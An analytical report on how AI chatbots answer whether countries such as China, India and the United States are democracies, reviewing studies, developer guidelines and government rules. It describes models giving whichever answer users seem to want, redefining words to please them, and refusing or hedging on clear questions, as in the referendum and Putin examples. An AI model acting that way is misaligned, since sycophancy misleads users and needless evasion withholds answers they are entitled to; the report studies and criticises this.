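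Some prompts did ask the model to concentrate on reasons for or against the user's belief, and the models often gave whichever answer the request favoured. Because the prompts came in opposed pairs, a model that ignored these requests would still appear to obey half of them. On whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the models obeyed 75% of the time. Even if they always obeyed when the request pointed to the right answer, they must also have obeyed in half the cases where it pointed to the wrong one. (Some questions were worded negatively, which makes a "no" ambiguous, so this is a rough estimate.)

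Some of the replies about triangles brought in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. A model can change a word's meaning in this way to give users the answer they seem to want, and it has far more room to do so with "democracy" than with "triangle."

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar readiness to answer in nine models asked about 24 issues, many of them disputes between countries. Direct questions produced an identifiable position in all but one of the 216 combinations of model and issue. The position stayed the same in only 118 combinations when the researchers reworded the question, added arguments or changed the language. Many of the prompts offered two options, such as Russia or Ukraine, so a neutral reply would again have meant ignoring the format.

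Some AI models don't give a plain answer even when asked for one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums. In the main version of the test, six models voted on all 48, DeepSeek and Qwen missed three between them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98%. Barmettler counted ambiguous or long replies as refusals, so some of Gemini's refusals may have been hedges, or plain answers with too much explanation. Even so, the models differed too much to generalize about how AI models answer.

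### What they write about democracy

Alali and colleagues asked nine models two questions that mention democracy. All nine answered that promoting democracy is a good foreign policy, a value judgement on which many people disagree. When asked whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, five answered yes and four no. Most of the models gave the same answer when the researchers reworded the question, so a user who consulted only one model would have seen little sign that the models disagreed.

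In *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026), the evaluation company Forum AI reported on a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs. One prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and another stated that they threaten it. According to Forum AI, ChatGPT agreed with both statements, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either. ChatGPT and Grok both failed, although Grok was consistent.

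Almost a quarter of the replies failed Forum AI's check for neutrality. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The widely quoted finding that 90% of answers about elections were flawed is less informative, because it combines political lean with factual errors and poor sources. Forum AI scored the replies with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is large relative to a failure rate of about 25%.

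Sources can also affect an answer about democracy. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has.

Forum AI's figures measure political lean, so a model that balanced everything could score well on them. Forum AI argues in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that models should be decisive where the evidence is overwhelming. It also observes that the leading models now mostly give measured, balanced replies about who is to blame for a current conflict, but this is a general impression and it gives no count.

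*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at how chatbots describe governments. In 2025, experts questioned the free versions of eight chatbots about sensitive topics in 15 countries, in English and local languages. One set of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic, and another scored the chatbots from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

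Most of the chatbots accurately described the authoritarian systems of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Several wrote that Egypt has tightly controlled multiparty elections, a dominant president and a powerful military. They were less consistent in explaining how the government keeps elections uncompetitive, for instance by disqualifying candidates, harassing opposition organisers or jailing challengers. These answers are not examples of false balance, but a reader who doubted the label "authoritarian" would need those details to check it.

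Average scores for neutrality and tone were high in every country, but balance averaged only 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. A low balance score means a reply left out relevant people or viewpoints. Giving a weak view too much room doesn't directly lower the balance score, though an expert might mark the reply down for accuracy. The two topics for India were caste and "bulldozer justice", the demolition of homes as a supposed law-and-order measure, so the scores don't measure how chatbots classify the country's political system.

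A reader's choice of chatbot and language can also change the answer. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model that Alali and colleagues tested, took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, including its treatment of minorities and its rule over Tibet. The other eight models mostly took the opposite side. But Barmettler found that a model's country of origin didn't predict its answers to a 75-question survey on Swiss policy. The difference may therefore be specific to topics that matter to the Chinese government, which plainly include whether China is a democracy.

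The language the user wrote in had the largest effect of the factors Alali and colleagues tested. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. Barmettler's test used the official referendum texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the four languages ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4.

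None of these studies asked models whether particular countries are democracies and checked the replies against V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* is about replacing the human coders who produce such data, not about answering readers' questions. The existing figures therefore can't show how often a chatbot would say "It depends on the definition" about North Korea. A direct test could copy the book-club benchmark and count that reply as an error for North Korea and Norway, and a flat yes or no as an error for India. A model that hedged on every country would score 0% on the clear cases and could do well only on the disputed ones.

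### Why models hedge

People usually blame hedging on the preferences of human raters, character training, system prompts or companies' fear of controversy. The evidence is strongest for system prompts, because a researcher can change the prompt without changing anything else about the model. In the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, an instruction to be neutral made replies more ambivalent. Anthropic also reports that its system prompt can substantially affect Claude's answers. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to use that prompt, so the same model may hedge in Anthropic's app and answer bluntly elsewhere.

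In character training, Anthropic rewards a model for replies that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Anthropic says it uses this training to make Claude treat political viewpoints equally, and reinforces it with system prompts. The company gives no comparison of the same model with and without the traits, so the size of the effect is unknown. A habit of avoiding a stance, learned on questions about abortion, might also spread to questions about North Korea, where it does harm, but that is a guess.

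The argument that rater preferences lead models to hedge rests mostly on incentives. Companies train models partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, balanced replies had higher average approval across conservatives and liberals than either one-sided replies or GPT's normal answers. Training that rewarded average approval would therefore favour balance on issues like those in the survey, but this doesn't show that past training had that effect. The research on raters that Barmettler cites concerns the opinions models express, and found that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, higher-income groups. That would explain a political lean better than it would explain hedging.

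Outsiders can only infer whether fear of controversy motivates AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's neutrality training as a response to political demands in the United States, but offers no inside evidence. Patterns of refusal are stronger evidence. Barmettler cites a study in which Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, refused 90% of Russian-language queries about Vladimir Putin and 19% of English ones. Bard could evidently answer questions about Putin, so a rule about sensitive topics is a natural explanation, although uneven training across languages is another. Adas and colleagues suggest that developers can hard-code models to avoid answering yes or no on topics such as abortion, but they didn't test this.

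The book-club benchmark provides a little direct evidence that a question's sensitivity affects how models answer. When the text identified the right person, Mythos 5.1 was very slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" if naming that person would confirm a social stereotype than if it would contradict one, even though the text was equally clear in both cases. The difference was smaller than in Mythos 5.

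Some replies may be vague because the model had little information to draw on. Dragomir and colleagues found that chatbots tended to use phrases about "tensions" and "debates" where the documentation was local or scattered, as with the conflict in West Papua. But several chatbots gave detailed accounts of police raids and online entrapment when asked about gay and transgender people's rights in Egypt, a subject human rights groups have documented for decades. That subject is at least as controversial as the West Papua conflict, so avoidance of controversy can't explain the difference.

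## What do developers and governments tell models to do?

Developers and governments have written many rules about when a model should present several views, but few deal with disputes over what a word means. "Is China a democracy?" is a good test of these rules. If the question is whether voters can replace the national government, the answer is no, although China's government defends a definition under which the answer is yes. A good rule would let a model answer plainly and mention the official definition where it helps the reader.

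Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detailed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also adjusts some default behaviours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is therefore a reasonable guide to the company's approach, though individual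 rules may have changed since.

### When should a model present several views?

On political topics, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be accurate and comprehensive, to err on the side of giving balanced information, and to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". They don't mention disagreement about what a word means, which can exist even when people agree on the facts and the moral questions.

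Read broadly, the rule applies to China because "democracy" is a term of praise and scholars have never agreed on its definition. But then it also applies to North Korea, and rewards false balance about both countries. Read narrowly, the rule applies only when people who know the subject disagree about the answer. It would still apply to India but not to China, at least when the question is how the country chooses its rulers. The narrow reading is more plausible because the same sentence also requires factual accuracy.

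Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, a skill sometimes called passing the Ideological Turing Test. A user who asks for the Chinese government's case should therefore get a fair account of it. But Claude doesn't have to include that case every time someone asks about China.

A further instruction is to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. This is harder when the question contains the loaded term. If a user asks for a yes or no on whether China is a democracy, Claude could give an informative description of how China selects its leaders without using the word "democracy", but the user might reasonably feel that Claude had dodged the question.

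OpenAI's 2025 rules required its models to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, by emphasising the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the models generally had to give context without taking a stance, although they had to condemn slavery and genocide outright. Where a topic had several perspectives, the models had to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

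This resembles the BBC Trust's idea of due weight, and it guards against false balance better than Anthropic's wording because it covers how much attention each view gets. Like due weight, it works less well for definitions, since evidence can't show that one is true. A definition's acceptance also depends on whom one counts. The Chinese definition has almost no support among scholars who measure democracy, but it might have a lot among the Chinese public. OpenAI's preference for views supported by reliable sources favours the scholars but doesn't quite settle whom to count.

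xAI, which publishes the system prompts for its Grok models, had a cruder rule in July 2025. When a question involved current events or subjective claims, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased. The rule didn't tell Grok how to weigh those sources, so a Chinese government white paper could end up on the same footing as V-Dem's data. A defender could reply that consulting every side doesn't require giving every side equal space.

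### Rules against vague answers

Askell and colleagues use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague or noncommittal answers that a model gives to avoid controversy or placate people. They count it as a breach of honesty, and they want Claude to treat honesty almost as an absolute rule. But the definition depends on the model's motive, and a reader who asks about China and gets "It depends on how you define democracy" can't tell whether the model was avoiding controversy or repeating a common phrase.

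Two of their other rules fit the case better. Claude must not try to create false impressions, even with statements that are technically true but misleading. It must also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, even when its view conflicts with a government's official position. This second rule applies whether Claude is vague out of cowardice or for innocent reasons. If Claude is nearly certain that China has no contested national elections, it shouldn't sound undecided.

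OpenAI's 2025 Spec prohibited "false neutrality" where there was no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Its examples were easy, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, for which the approved answer was a simple yes. They don't help much with China, where the difficulty is deciding whether the government's definition counts as a valid opposing perspective. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

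In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One unacceptable reply describes the square's cultural importance and the founding of the People's Republic there in 1949, but leaves out the 1989 massacre. OpenAI marked this reply as evading the point of the question, although its historical claims are true. By the same standard, a paragraph on how long scholars have argued over the word "democracy" would be evasive if it were the whole reply to a question about China.

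OpenAI also ranked possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking seems to discourage hedging, but how strongly it does so depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected scores are:

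- Confident answer: 4*p*
- Hedged answer: 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- No answer: 2

With these scores, a confident answer is best when *p* is above 0.5 and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scored −4 instead of 0, the order of the five outcomes would be the same, but a confident answer would score 8*p* − 4 on average, and hedging would be best when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.83. A model therefore needs more than the ranking to decide when to hedge. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking for more caution when mistakes would do more harm.

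Under either set of scores, a model that is 99% sure should answer plainly, so the ranking supports a plain answer about China's elections. The ranking doesn't help with India, because neither yes nor no is right until someone chooses a definition. More research on India would improve the model's facts but might not remove the need to choose a definition.

In 2025, OpenAI allowed its model to hedge when users asked whether it was conscious. The model could say that it was quite uncertain because there was no universally agreed definition of consciousness and no foolproof way to detect it. OpenAI called this a practical choice that it believed reflected the scientific consensus. The reply is defensible because experts disagree about whether AI could be conscious, as well as about what the word means.

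Replacing "consciousness" with "democracy" would turn that reply into an answer about China. Its claim about definitions would still be true, but its uncertainty would be unjustified. A model might make the same substitution if it learned the pattern from training without learning what justified it. Askell and colleagues warn that training a model to behave in one narrow way often has broad effects. For example, they fear that a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule to add a caveat to every political answer might have a similar effect.

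### Answering before settling the definition

Askell and colleagues don't think Claude needs to define "goodness" or "virtue" to act well. When they use an ethical term without explaining it, they generally mean whatever it normally means in that context, and they don't want Claude to delay decisions to clarify it further. They are writing about ethical conduct, but the point also applies to classifying governments. People use "democracy" competently without a final definition, and in most conversations a country without contested elections plainly doesn't qualify.

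Askell and colleagues ask Claude to help preserve democratic institutions without defining them, and they list elections, courts and a free press among the checks that make power accountable. A supporter of the Chinese system could object that this builds a liberal view of politics into the model. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and aim for value judgements that a wide range of people could feel reasonably comfortable with.

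The normal usage of "democracy" is enough to decide whether China is one, but not whether India is, because it doesn't settle how free the press has to be in a democracy.

OpenAI's 2025 advice on ambiguous requests offers a way to handle both countries. In one example, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counted it as a mistake to reply only by asking which city the user meant. For China, a model following this advice would say something like, "No, if you mean a country whose voters can replace the government. Chinese officials use the word for a system in which the ruling party consults the people." This shows which meaning the model assumed, so a user who meant something else can say so.

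In another example, a user asks for the roster of the Giants, a name shared by teams in baseball and American football. OpenAI considered it a mistake to guess the team without further context, and recommended asking a clarifying question or giving a comprehensive answer. The question about India is closer to this example. A comprehensive answer would usually serve the user better than a clarifying question, because explaining which definitions India meets takes only a few sentences.

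Askell and colleagues also suggest imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, because how Claude answers it is more like a policy than a single choice. For the question about China, a plain answer followed by a sentence on the official theory would help nearly all of them, while "It depends" would help hardly any.

Some users will ask why China's government calls the country a democracy. Askell and colleagues say Claude can answer accurately within a framework if it is clear from context that it is doing so. Their example is explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything. Claude can likewise explain the official theory without endorsing it.

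### Who can change the defaults?

Many of these rules are defaults. A business that builds a product on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for instance to help students practise arguing one side of a debate, but it cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. OpenAI's 2025 rules gave businesses more freedom. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction.

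OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions, not hints from the context, can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. A user who merely sounds sympathetic to Beijing should therefore get the same facts as anyone else. OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT.

These rules would matter if a state broadcaster built a news app and told the model to call China a democracy. The 2025 Spec allowed a model to follow such an instruction, although OpenAI's separate usage policies might have prohibited the app. For Claude, the outcome depends on whether "China is a democracy" is false information or a true statement under an unusual definition. If the app didn't explain the definition, most users would take the statement to mean that Chinese voters can replace their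 government. Askell and colleagues' rule against misleading implications suggests that Claude should refuse.

### What governments require

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to everything AI companies offer the public, and sets two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
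- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers to favour an ideological dogma. The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued guidance in December 2025. It tells agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of how the model works. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that fails to comply may have to pay for removing its model.

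The two principles agree on a question such as "How does China choose its president?" but can conflict when the question contains a contested word. Truth-seeking favours a plain no to "Is China a democracy?", but someone could complain that the answer assumes a liberal definition of democracy, and that choosing this definition was an ideological judgement. A vendor that wanted to avoid complaints might prefer a model that said "it depends", and the neutrality principle would then reward false balance.

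Defenders of the order can reply that neutrality forbids manipulating an answer, and that reporting the absence of contested elections is not manipulation. The order also allows judgements that users can readily find out about. A model that answers "No, because voters cannot replace the national government" discloses the standard it used, so its answer arguably satisfies both principles.

The reply is weaker when the question is whether the United States is still a liberal democracy. V-Dem's latest report puts the country in a category below liberal democracy, though with some doubt, and the agency buying the model belongs to the government V-Dem is assessing. A vendor that could lose a contract has a financial reason to make its model sound more uncertain than the evidence warrants, even if no official asks it to.

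China's rules create different incentives. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold the "core socialist values", which include democracy, and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A provider would take an obvious risk by letting its model say plainly that China is not a democracy, although the measures don't dictate an answer to that question. Even a balanced answer might be risky, because it would treat the official view as open to doubt. This may partly explain why DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government in Alali and colleagues' test.

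### Two academic proposals

Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no model can be completely neutral, because political views enter through its training data, its developers' choices and its users. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and suggest several ways to get closer to it. In a single reply, a model can refuse to answer, avoid taking a position, present a range of reasonable views, or take a position and be open about doing so.

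When a model is asked whether China is a democracy, refusing or avoiding a position would withhold an answer that the evidence supports. Presenting a range of reasonable views would be better, but someone has to decide whether the official Chinese definition is reasonable, which is the same problem as deciding whether it is admissible. Taking a position openly works best, since the model can answer no and name contested elections as its standard. Fisher and colleagues offer these techniques as options with different drawbacks, so a developer could follow their advice and still choose evasion. In fairness, they mainly address political disputes that have no agreed answer, where withholding a verdict does less harm.

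They also suggest that a variety of models could make the whole market more neutral than any one product. Users can already get different answers about China from DeepSeek and from American models, but this doesn't help people who use only one.

Jonathan Stray's standard, "maximum equal approval", picks the reply with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, after ruling out any that does worse than another with one side and no better with the other. Suppose critics and supporters of China's government rated four replies as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

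| Reply to "Is China a democracy?" | Critics' approval | Supporters' approval |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Yes." | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "It depends on the definition." | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "It has no contested national elections, but its government defines democracy differently." | 0.8 | 0.5 |

No reply is ruled out, and "It depends on the definition" wins because its gap is zero, so the standard favors an evasion. If supporters' approval of the longest reply rose from 0.5 to 0.6, they would approve of it as much as the evasion, and critics would approve of it more. The evasion would then be ruled out, and the more informative reply would win. A small change in one group's opinion would reverse the result, although nothing about China had changed. A small group also has as much influence as a large one.

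Stray and colleagues would answer that they designed the standard for disputes about values. That restriction is sensible but hard to apply here. Critics of China's government see a factual question about elections, while its supporters see a question about what makes a government good. Someone has to decide which kind of question it is before applying the standard, and they can't decide that from approval ratings.

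## How can one tell a useful caveat from an evasion?

Four questions identify evasions better than a search for stock phrases, because words that are evasive about one country can be a fair caveat about another. For each question, the table pairs a reply that fails with one that passes.

| Question to ask | A reply that fails | A reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Would the verdict change under the rival definition? | "Whether Switzerland is a democracy today depends on your definition." | "Switzerland in 1960 was a democracy if votes for men are enough. If women must have the vote too, it wasn't one until 1971." |
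| Does the caveat name that definition and give the result? | "Poland is a democracy, though not by every definition." | "Poland is a democracy. V-Dem's yearly report doesn't place it among the liberal democracies, which also need strong checks on the government and well-protected rights." |
| Would an equally clear case with different politics get the same caveat? | "Saudi Arabia has its own tradition of consultation, so views differ on whether it is democratic," from a model that answers "No" about Cuba. | "No. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy without national elections," from the same model. |
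| Could the reader act on the answer? | "Mexico's democratic status is complex and contested." | "V-Dem's yearly report puts Mexico narrowly among the autocracies for 2025 and marks the call as uncertain. If your essay needs two columns, put Mexico there and add a note." |

The two replies about Switzerland use the same caveat and differ only in the year. In 1960, the answer depended on the definition. Today Switzerland is in the highest class that Nord and colleagues use, and it also easily meets less demanding definitions.

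The same check works for doubts about facts or thresholds, where the test is whether the answer would change depending on how the doubt was settled. If an inquiry cleared India's election commission of removing voters unfairly, the complaints about pressure on journalists would remain, so V-Dem would probably keep its label. But proof that opposition voters had been purged might change the answer under the minimal definition, which requires only fair elections, so a caveat about the voter rolls belongs beside that definition.

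The failing reply about Poland is true, but readers can't tell which definition Poland doesn't meet or whether that matters. Asking for a definition's name and result also exposes bluffing, because a writer with no particular definition in mind can't supply them. A model could still invent a definition, so readers should be able to look it up.

Applying the third question takes at least two replies, because the Saudi answer sounds courteous until one sees the Cuban one. The two countries must also be equally clear cases. Nord and colleagues class both Saudi Arabia and Cuba as closed autocracies, without the plus sign that marks a country as possibly belonging to the class above. The same comparison is useful for democracies, since the United Kingdom and Canada share the United States' classification of "electoral democracy" with a plus sign. A model that volunteers this label for the United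 States but never would for the United Kingdom is probably reacting to headlines.

A model that hedged about every country would treat Cuba and Saudi Arabia alike, so equal treatment is weak evidence that a caveat is useful unless the caveat also matters to the verdict.

Whether a reader can act on the answer depends on who is asking. A student needs to know which column to put Mexico in, and a journalist may need a word for a headline. Someone who is just curious should at least learn something new and true about the country. They don't learn that from "complex and contested", since the phrase would fit almost any country.

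None of this checks the facts. A reply can have a relevant, specific and even-handed caveat and still give the wrong election result.

### Five worked answers

For "Is North Korea a democracy?", a good reply is short:

> No. North Korea holds elections, but voters cannot remove the ruling party. In the official results for March 2026, the party and its partners won every seat.

The reply gives its verdict first because the verdict is the same under every serious definition of democracy, so a reader who stops after one word has the right answer. The rest gives a reason, for readers who have heard that North Korea holds elections. The reply names no democracy measure because attributing the verdict to one would hint at a dispute. The word "official" identifies the source of the result without vouching for the count. Asking what the user means by "democracy" would only delay the answer.

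China needs one more sentence:

> No. Voters elect local congresses directly, but there are no opposition parties, and nobody can vote the Communist Party out of national power. China's government calls the system a "whole-process people's democracy", by which it means that the Party consults the public and meets its needs.

The reply gives the official definition last, because putting it first would make the "no" read like one side of an even debate. It spells out what the definition says so that readers can recognise the phrase when they meet it elsewhere. It doesn't introduce the definition with "however", because the official theory doesn't contradict the point that the Party stays in power.

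A good reason to include this sentence for China's government but not North Korea's is that Beijing has published a long account of what it means by "democracy", which readers may come across and misunderstand. China's power would not be a good reason, because the reply would then fail the comparison with an equally clear case. A model can apply the same rule to both countries by explaining an official definition if the government has set it out in detail or the user brings it up. Under that rule, someone who asks why North Korea has "Democratic" in its name should also get an explanation.

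Botswana is harder to answer because the right reply has changed. In 2023, it would have been:

> Yes, Botswana is a democracy by most measures. Several parties compete, and both EIU and V-Dem's yearly report count it as one. But the same party has governed since independence in 1966, so it has not yet lost an election and handed over power. One dataset that requires such a handover lists Botswana as a dictatorship, but flags the entry as a possible mistake.

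Readers learn from the word "yet" that evidence is missing and what would supply it. The reply should include the dataset's flag because saying only that the dataset "lists Botswana as a dictatorship" would overstate what its makers believed.

The caveat stopped applying in 2024, when Botswana's ruling party lost the election and left office peacefully. A model should now answer, "Yes. The ruling party lost the 2024 election and handed over power." It may not do so automatically, because decades of older text describe a party that has never lost. Checking the latest scores might not help either, because they don't show that the main doubt is gone. Freedom House rates Botswana Free, with 75 out of 100, unchanged from the year before. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), which covers the election year, ranks it 35th, down two places.

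If a user asks today whether Botswana was a democracy in 2023, the model should take later events into account, because the handover of power in 2024 is good evidence about the ruling party's intentions a year earlier.

For India, a plain yes or no would hide a real disagreement:

> India is a democracy if competitive elections are enough, because its governments have lost national elections. Organisations that also look at the press and civil society disagree. For 2025, EIU called India a "flawed democracy", Freedom House rated it "Partly Free", and V-Dem's yearly report classed it as an "electoral autocracy". All three have lowered India's score over the past two decades.

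The reply puts the condition before the "yes" because the "yes" isn't safe without it. This is still better than opening with "It depends", since readers learn in the first sentence what the answer depends on. The reply names three organisations because they disagree, and puts their labels in quotation marks because each is a technical term with its own rules. It attributes the harshest label to V-Dem's yearly report, not to V-Dem as a whole.

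The reply's doubt is about the press and civil society, and EIU's own scores support this. In *Democracy Index 2024*, India scored 8.67 out of 10 for its electoral process but 6.18 for civil liberties. Its overall score fell from 7.29 that year to 6.96 the next, but its label remained "flawed democracy". A model with year-old figures would therefore get the label right but miss one of the year's largest falls.

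The reply leaves out rankings. The Wire reported that India had dropped from 100th to 105th of 179 countries on V-Dem's liberal index. A country can lose places because others improve, so its score is better evidence of a change than its rank.

The model doesn't need to ask the user for a definition here, because the main possibilities fit into a few sentences. Asking helps when the user's purpose comes with a definition that the model can't guess, as when someone is checking whether India counts as a "democratic country" under the rules of a grant. Even then, the model can give the general answer and ask for the rule's wording in the same reply. Askell and colleagues, in Anthropic's guidance for Claude, ask it to look for the goal behind a request as well as the literal request, and a grant applicant's goal is to find out whether they qualify.

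The answer about the United States in December 2026 is the most sensitive to dates:

> Yes, by nearly every measure. In the November 2026 midterms the president's party lost seats, and the president accepted the results. But ratings for 2025 show much weaker checks on presidential power. V-Dem's yearly report no longer counts the country as a liberal democracy, though it treats that as uncertain, and the Polity project says it is no longer a democracy. These ratings don't take the midterms into account.

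The reply includes "nearly" because Polity, a well-known measure, differs from the others. A flat "yes" would hide that difference, while opening with Polity would make its result look typical. The reply leaves out EIU's label, "flawed democracy", because it would mislead readers who didn't know its history. According to Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump's Inauguration*, the United States has been in that category since 2016. The reply also omits a striking finding that NPR (2026) reported in March, that scholars surveyed by Bright Line Watch put the country nearly midway between liberal democracy and dictatorship. The middle of that scale has no agreed meaning, but many readers would take the finding to mean that the country is half a dictatorship.

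A recent publication date doesn't guarantee recent evidence. Nord and colleagues published in March 2026, but their election scores describe the November 2024 vote. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) came out in November 2026, but its coverage stops at 16 October, before the midterms. It puts government accountability and media freedom in its most serious category of concern and describes elections as "under pressure". In September, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) covered an assessment by the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance that found American democratic performance at its lowest in the 50 years the institute has measured.

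The midterms are strong evidence for the "yes". In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee argues that the election worked as a normal check on an unpopular president. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and losing candidates had so far conceded. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the state's districts to win 11 of its 14 seats in the House of Representatives, but Democrats looked likely to win 10 of them. Lee had predicted in September that the election would be normal, when the prediction could still have been proved wrong.

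Okafor (2026) is gloomier, arguing in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy* that American democracy is still in trouble. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because Nord and colleagues' main complaints were not about elections. A well-run midterm does little to answer those complaints, although a Congress with more opposition members might. The caveat about presidential power should stay until new ratings or events give a reason to drop it.

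### Objections to plain answers

AI could make opinion more uniform by giving more than a billion users the same plain answer, but that is a weak reason to hedge about North Korea. Nobody benefits from a variety of opinions about whether its voters can remove their rulers. Hedging wouldn't preserve variety anyway, because users who were all told "It depends on your definition" would be getting the same mistaken answer.

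The worry is more serious when the answer is wrong or one-sided. Newspapers make different mistakes and can correct one another, while a popular model repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks. It could also give a few rating organisations great influence by habitually quoting them. Our World in Data concludes that the best measure depends on the question, and counts the variety of measures as a strength. Readers would lose the benefit of that variety if a model always quoted V-Dem. Giving a checkable reason with each verdict helps because readers can dispute the reason, but it doesn't remove the problem, since most people won't check.

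Another objection is that the user may want the debate and not the verdict. The wording often makes this clear, as when someone asks, "What are the arguments over whether China is a democracy?" A one-word answer wouldn't help them. When the wording is unclear, it is usually safer to open with the verdict. Someone who wanted the debate then has to read only one extra sentence, whereas an answer that opens with the debate might make someone who wanted the verdict read five paragraphs to find it, or give up.

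An early verdict can influence how people read what follows, so a teacher who wants a class to work out the answer has good reason to tell the model to withhold it. Following that instruction isn't evasion, because the teacher knows the model is withholding its answer and asked it to.

People who prefer caution may argue that a wrong plain answer does more harm than an unnecessary hedge. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow that hedging is safer. Let *p* be the chance that the plain answer is wrong, *L* the harm if it is, and *H* the harm of hedging when the plain answer would have been right. Suppose, generously, that a hedge does no harm when the plain answer would have been wrong. The expected harms are:

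- Plain answer: *p* × *L*
- Hedge: (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as a needless hedge, so *L* = 20*H*. The plain answer is then better whenever *p*, the chance that it is wrong, is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. At a 1% chance of error, the expected harm is 0.2*H* for the plain answer and 0.99*H* for the hedge, so the hedge is about five times as harmful. At a 10% chance of error, the expected harm is 2*H* for the plain answer and 0.9*H* for the hedge, so the hedge is better.

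The factor of 20 is invented, and for some questions it should be far higher. But the calculation shows that the objection holds only if there is a real chance of error as well as a large harm, and for North Korea that chance is tiny. Askell and colleagues similarly write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". A model can also reduce *L* by including the date and the reason, since readers can then spot a mistake. Someone who reads "No, because the ruling party has never lost" about Botswana can reply that it lost in 2024.

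The hardest objection concerns people whose status is at stake. Calling Switzerland in 1960 a democracy without a caveat treats the exclusion of half its adults from voting as a detail. A good answer would include that caveat anyway, because it changes the verdict under some definitions. The present-day United States is a harder case. According to Freedom House, Puerto Rico, Washington, D.C., and four overseas territories each elect a delegate to the House of Representatives who can't take part in floor votes. No leading measure classifies the country as undemocratic for that reason, but a Puerto Rican who asks whether the United States is a democracy may find "Yes" incomplete, even insulting.

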